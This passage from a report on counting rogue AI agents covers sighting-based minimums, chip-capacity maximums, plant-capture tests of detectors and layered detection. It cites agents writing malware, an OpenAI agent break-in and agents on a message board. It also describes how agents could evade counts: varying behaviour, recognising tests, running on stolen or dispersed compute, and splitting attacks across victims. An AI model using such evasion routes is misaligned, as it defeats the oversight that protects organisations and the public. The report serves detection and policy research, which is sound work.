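3. Agents can attack many targets at once. Skilled human attackers have limited time, so security teams have been able to give their attacks special attention. The teams may not manage that if sophisticated attacks become common.

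When agents vary their behaviour, they are less likely to be detected, and the probability may fall a little more each year. An attack split between several companies could appear in their figures as separate small incidents, or in none of them because each part looks harmless. When there are more attacks than investigators can handle, their capacity limits the count. A team that can investigate 50 cases a day will confirm at most 50, whether there are 60 real attacks or 6,000.

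The report's prediction is plausible, but it is not a measurement. According to the report, early research has found some recognisable patterns in agents' behaviour, but these are likely to be short-lived. The report also says that policymakers have "almost no empirical basis" for judging how autonomous attacks are changing the threats they face.

Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes about 12 agents that the security company found writing and testing malware in a customer's network in May. Their operator later stole data and deployed ransomware. Sophos could identify the agents because their development tools were still on a device it could examine. It found no evidence of AI in the finished malware, so a victim's records might have contained no trace of the agents that helped build it.

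Sophos concludes that the records of many attacks don't show AI's role, and that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can show, though it can't say by how much. It also reports that nobody has confirmed fully autonomous intrusions on a large scale, so the uncounted cases may mostly involve people who use agents as tools.

Models have become better at recognising tests, so an agent's behaviour in a detection trial may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

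### Minimum numbers from sightings

Confirmed sightings give a minimum population even when other agents avoid detection. If investigators have confirmed that about 1,200 agents used the message board in the Hugging Face incident, at least that many existed. This minimum requires no assumption about detection probability, but investigators have to avoid counting the same agent twice.

Statistical methods such as Chao's bound can raise the minimum population estimate above the number of sightings. According to *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012), estimates of the undetected share converge on the highest minimum that the data can support when the chances of capture could vary in any way. More data makes the minimum more precise but does not turn it into an estimate of the total.

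Minimum numbers also go out of date. The 1,200 agents ran in July, and that count doesn't show how many are running in December. Adding up confirmed sightings over a year gives a minimum for the footprint but not for the live population.

### Maximum numbers from computing capacity

Every running agent needs a model, and the model needs a processor. The number of available processors therefore limits the live population, even if nobody can detect a single agent. If C chips are unaccounted for, each copy of the model needs c of them, and each copy can serve s instances at once, the maximum is

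N = C × s / c

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million are counted in the total for China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

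The number of chips each copy needs depends on the model. According to Air and colleagues, the largest open model that copied itself in their experiments runs on two H100 chips, and the smaller ones run on a single A100, an older chip. If a million chips are unaccounted for and each copy needs two, at most 500,000 copies could be running on them.

That figure assumes that every instance has a model copy to itself, which would be wasteful. Providers normally have one copy answer many users at once. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, the calculation of how many users a rack of chips can serve requires only that each gets at least 35 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. Agents also spend part of their time waiting for web pages and commands, when they need no processor. The value of s therefore matters a great deal:

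| Unaccounted chips | Chips per model copy | Instances per copy | Maximum live population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 | 1 | 500,000 |
| 1 million | 2 | 20 | 10 million |
| 4.5 million | 2 | 20 | 45 million |
| 4.5 million | 1 | 20 | 90 million |

All these maximums are well above the 100,000 rogue instances forecast in the *AI 2027* variation, so they don't rule that forecast out. At 20 instances per copy, that population would need only 10,000 H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect a data centre with about 10,000 such chips, or 10 megawatts of power, but the agents could be spread over many smaller sites. A state with the chips could probably hide separate clusters of 5,000, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

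Better chip records could lower the maximum. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a census of data-centre chips could fairly easily cover nearly all of them, because a few multinational companies own the vast majority. If the census reduced the number of unaccounted-for chips to 50,000, the second row's maximum would fall from 10 million to 500,000.

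However, a rogue agent could also use chips that are accounted for, such as those in a hijacked server whose owner appears in the census or in a cloud machine rented under a false name. The totals also leave out consumer graphics cards, some of which can run small agents. An agent that sends its questions to a commercial model needs no AI chip of its own. A true maximum would have to include all of this capacity, and would probably be too high to be useful. The calculation works best for a narrower question, such as how many agents a secret data centre could run.

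The maximum also rises over time. Chip performance per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year, and capable models keep getting smaller, so the same amount of electricity can support more agents each year.

An estimate based on computing capacity can measure the amount of work done rather than the number of agents. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates about 7 million "workers" by dividing the tokens that OpenAI's models process in a day by the tokens that a person effectively processes in a working day. The number of agents could be lower if each does the work of several such workers, or far higher if most are idle much of the time.

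### Testing detectors with planted agents

Researchers could measure detection probability by releasing their own agents and recording how many the instruments find. Statisticians call this plant-capture and have used it to count homeless people. *Plant-Capture Methods for Estimating Population Size from Uncertain Plant Captures* (Wang, Lysy and Béliveau, 2024) reanalyses the best-known example. On a night in March 1990, the US Census Bureau sent staff to count people sleeping rough at selected places in five cities. Decoys trained to dress and act like homeless people had been placed there, and they later reported whether the staff had counted them.

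If the staff counted Y people in total, including decoys, and counted each person with probability p, then Y/p people were present. Subtracting the M decoys leaves the estimate:

H = Y/p − M

| City | Decoys | Estimated chance of being counted | People counted, including decoys | Estimated homeless people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | 58 | 84% | 109 | 70 | 61 to 87 |
| Phoenix | 26 | 81% | 104 | 102 | 87 to 135 |
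| New York | 94 | 69% | 1,240 | 1,709 | 1,494 to 2,056 |
| Los Angeles | 25 | 69% | 217 | 290 | 233 to 415 |
| Chicago | 13 | 22% | 11 | 37 | 11 to 156 |

The chance of being counted varied so much between cities that New York's figure would have been useless in Chicago. Chicago's own estimate is very uncertain because the city had only 13 decoys, 5 of whom were unsure whether anyone had counted them.

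A test with AI agents could work in the same way. Researchers might send 200 harmless agents to websites that had agreed to take part, and the detectors might flag 60 of them, or 30%. If the detectors also flagged 300 other agents and made no false alarms, the estimate would be 300 / 0.3 = 1,000 agents, with a 95% interval of roughly 820 to 1,270. The researchers could tell which of their agents had been flagged by comparing their own records with the websites' logs, whereas the decoys of 1990 had to guess whether they had been noticed.

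When the detection rate is low, researchers need to plant many more agents to estimate it precisely. If the detectors flagged only 2 of the 200 planted agents, the true rate could be between about 0.1% and 3.6%, and the 300 other agents they flagged could represent a population of anywhere from 8,400 to 250,000. If they flagged none of the planted agents, researchers could estimate only a minimum population.

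The method depends on the planted agents being as easy to detect as the real ones. In the example with a 30% detection rate, if the real agents hid better and the detectors caught only 3% of them, the true population would be 10,000 instead of 1,000. Researchers could plant several kinds of agent, from careless to very cautious, and publish a separate estimate for each. The result would be a range of estimates, each with a stated assumption about how well the real agents hide.

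Planted agents also provide no information about places the instruments don't cover. *Estimating numbers of unsheltered homeless people through plant-capture and postcount survey methods* (Hopper, Shinn and colleagues, 2008) used decoys in New York to estimate how many visible people the counters had missed, but needed a separate survey of people who used homeless services to account for those who were out of sight. Investigators could similarly take agents discovered in another way, for example in OpenAI's transcripts, and check how many of them outside sensors had recorded.

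Researchers would have to repeat the test regularly because detection rates change. New York City normally places decoys in its annual count, but its *HOPE 2021 Results* explains that the city could not do so that year and used detection rates from earlier years instead. The pandemic had changed the hours of the count and closed the subway overnight, so the old rates may not have been right. Agents and detectors change much faster than a city's streets, so a rate from last year could be badly out of date.

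### Instruments with different blind spots

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose to address the detection gap with "detection-in-depth", the use of several layers of detection because no single one will be enough. One layer identifies agents when they enter a system, for example through signed identifiers. Another monitors what they do inside it, using honeypots and AI systems that sort through security alerts. A third lets organisations combine their observations through a proposed international exchange, where AI companies, cloud providers and others would share signs of attacks.

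One argument for layered defenses is that an attacker that fails at one barrier has to try again, and every attempt is another chance to detect it. With a 5% chance of detection per attempt, an agent that needs 20 attempts has a 36% chance of escaping notice. With a 10% chance per attempt, this falls to 12%.

Combining instruments can also improve a count, provided that they miss different agents. Three instruments that each detect 30% of agents independently would together detect about 66%. If all three detect the same 30%, the second and third add nothing, and researchers could wrongly conclude from the perfect overlap that hardly any agents were missing. A honeypot and a network telescope are both likely to miss an agent that never looks for vulnerable machines, so adding a cloud company's billing records would help more than adding another honeypot. Researchers could check whether the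 instruments miss the same agents by sending the same planted agents past all of them and seeing which ones none detected.

### Could capable agents escape every count?

Some people expect the most capable agents to escape every count, just as critics of honeypots for rogue agents expect these agents to recognise every trap. On this view, counts will mainly record clumsy agents, and low numbers will be falsely reassuring.

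Others reply that an agent can't hide everything, because it needs computing power, money and contact with other systems. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could spend about $75 a day on access to a commercial model. A thousand such agents would spend about $27 million a year, and somebody would have to process the payments. The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed were most confident in monitoring traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models, since any agent that relies on those models has to contact the companies.

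Agents leave records, but a record does not guarantee that anyone will detect the agent. Ordinary developers use the same models, so an agent's traffic and payments may look normal. OpenAI had its own agents' records and still took 54 days to discover the Medicare break-in. Agents can also avoid leaving some of these records by using stolen computing power. Bollinger and colleagues describe the outside traces of an agent that runs its own model on its operator's hardware as "close to zero".

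The disagreement is about the lowest detection probability any agent can achieve. If every agent had at least a 1% chance of being detected in a given month, 50 sightings that month would imply a population of no more than about 5,000, allowing for chance variation. If the lowest probability were 0.01%, the same 50 sightings would be consistent with 500,000 agents. Agents' need for resources is a good reason to think the lowest probability is above zero, but setting a useful upper limit on the population requires an estimate of that probability. Tests with the most cautious planted agents could provide a rough estimate, though a real agent might hide better than any that researchers had built.

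Large groups of agents are more likely to be exposed than small ones. If each agent independently has a 0.1% chance per month of exposing its group, a group of 5,000 has a 99% chance of exposure within a month, while a group of 20 has a 2% chance. Copies of one agent may share the same habits, so their mistakes may not be independent, and a large group could stay hidden longer than this suggests. But if the copies used the same accounts or servers, a single mistake could lead investigators to many of them at once.
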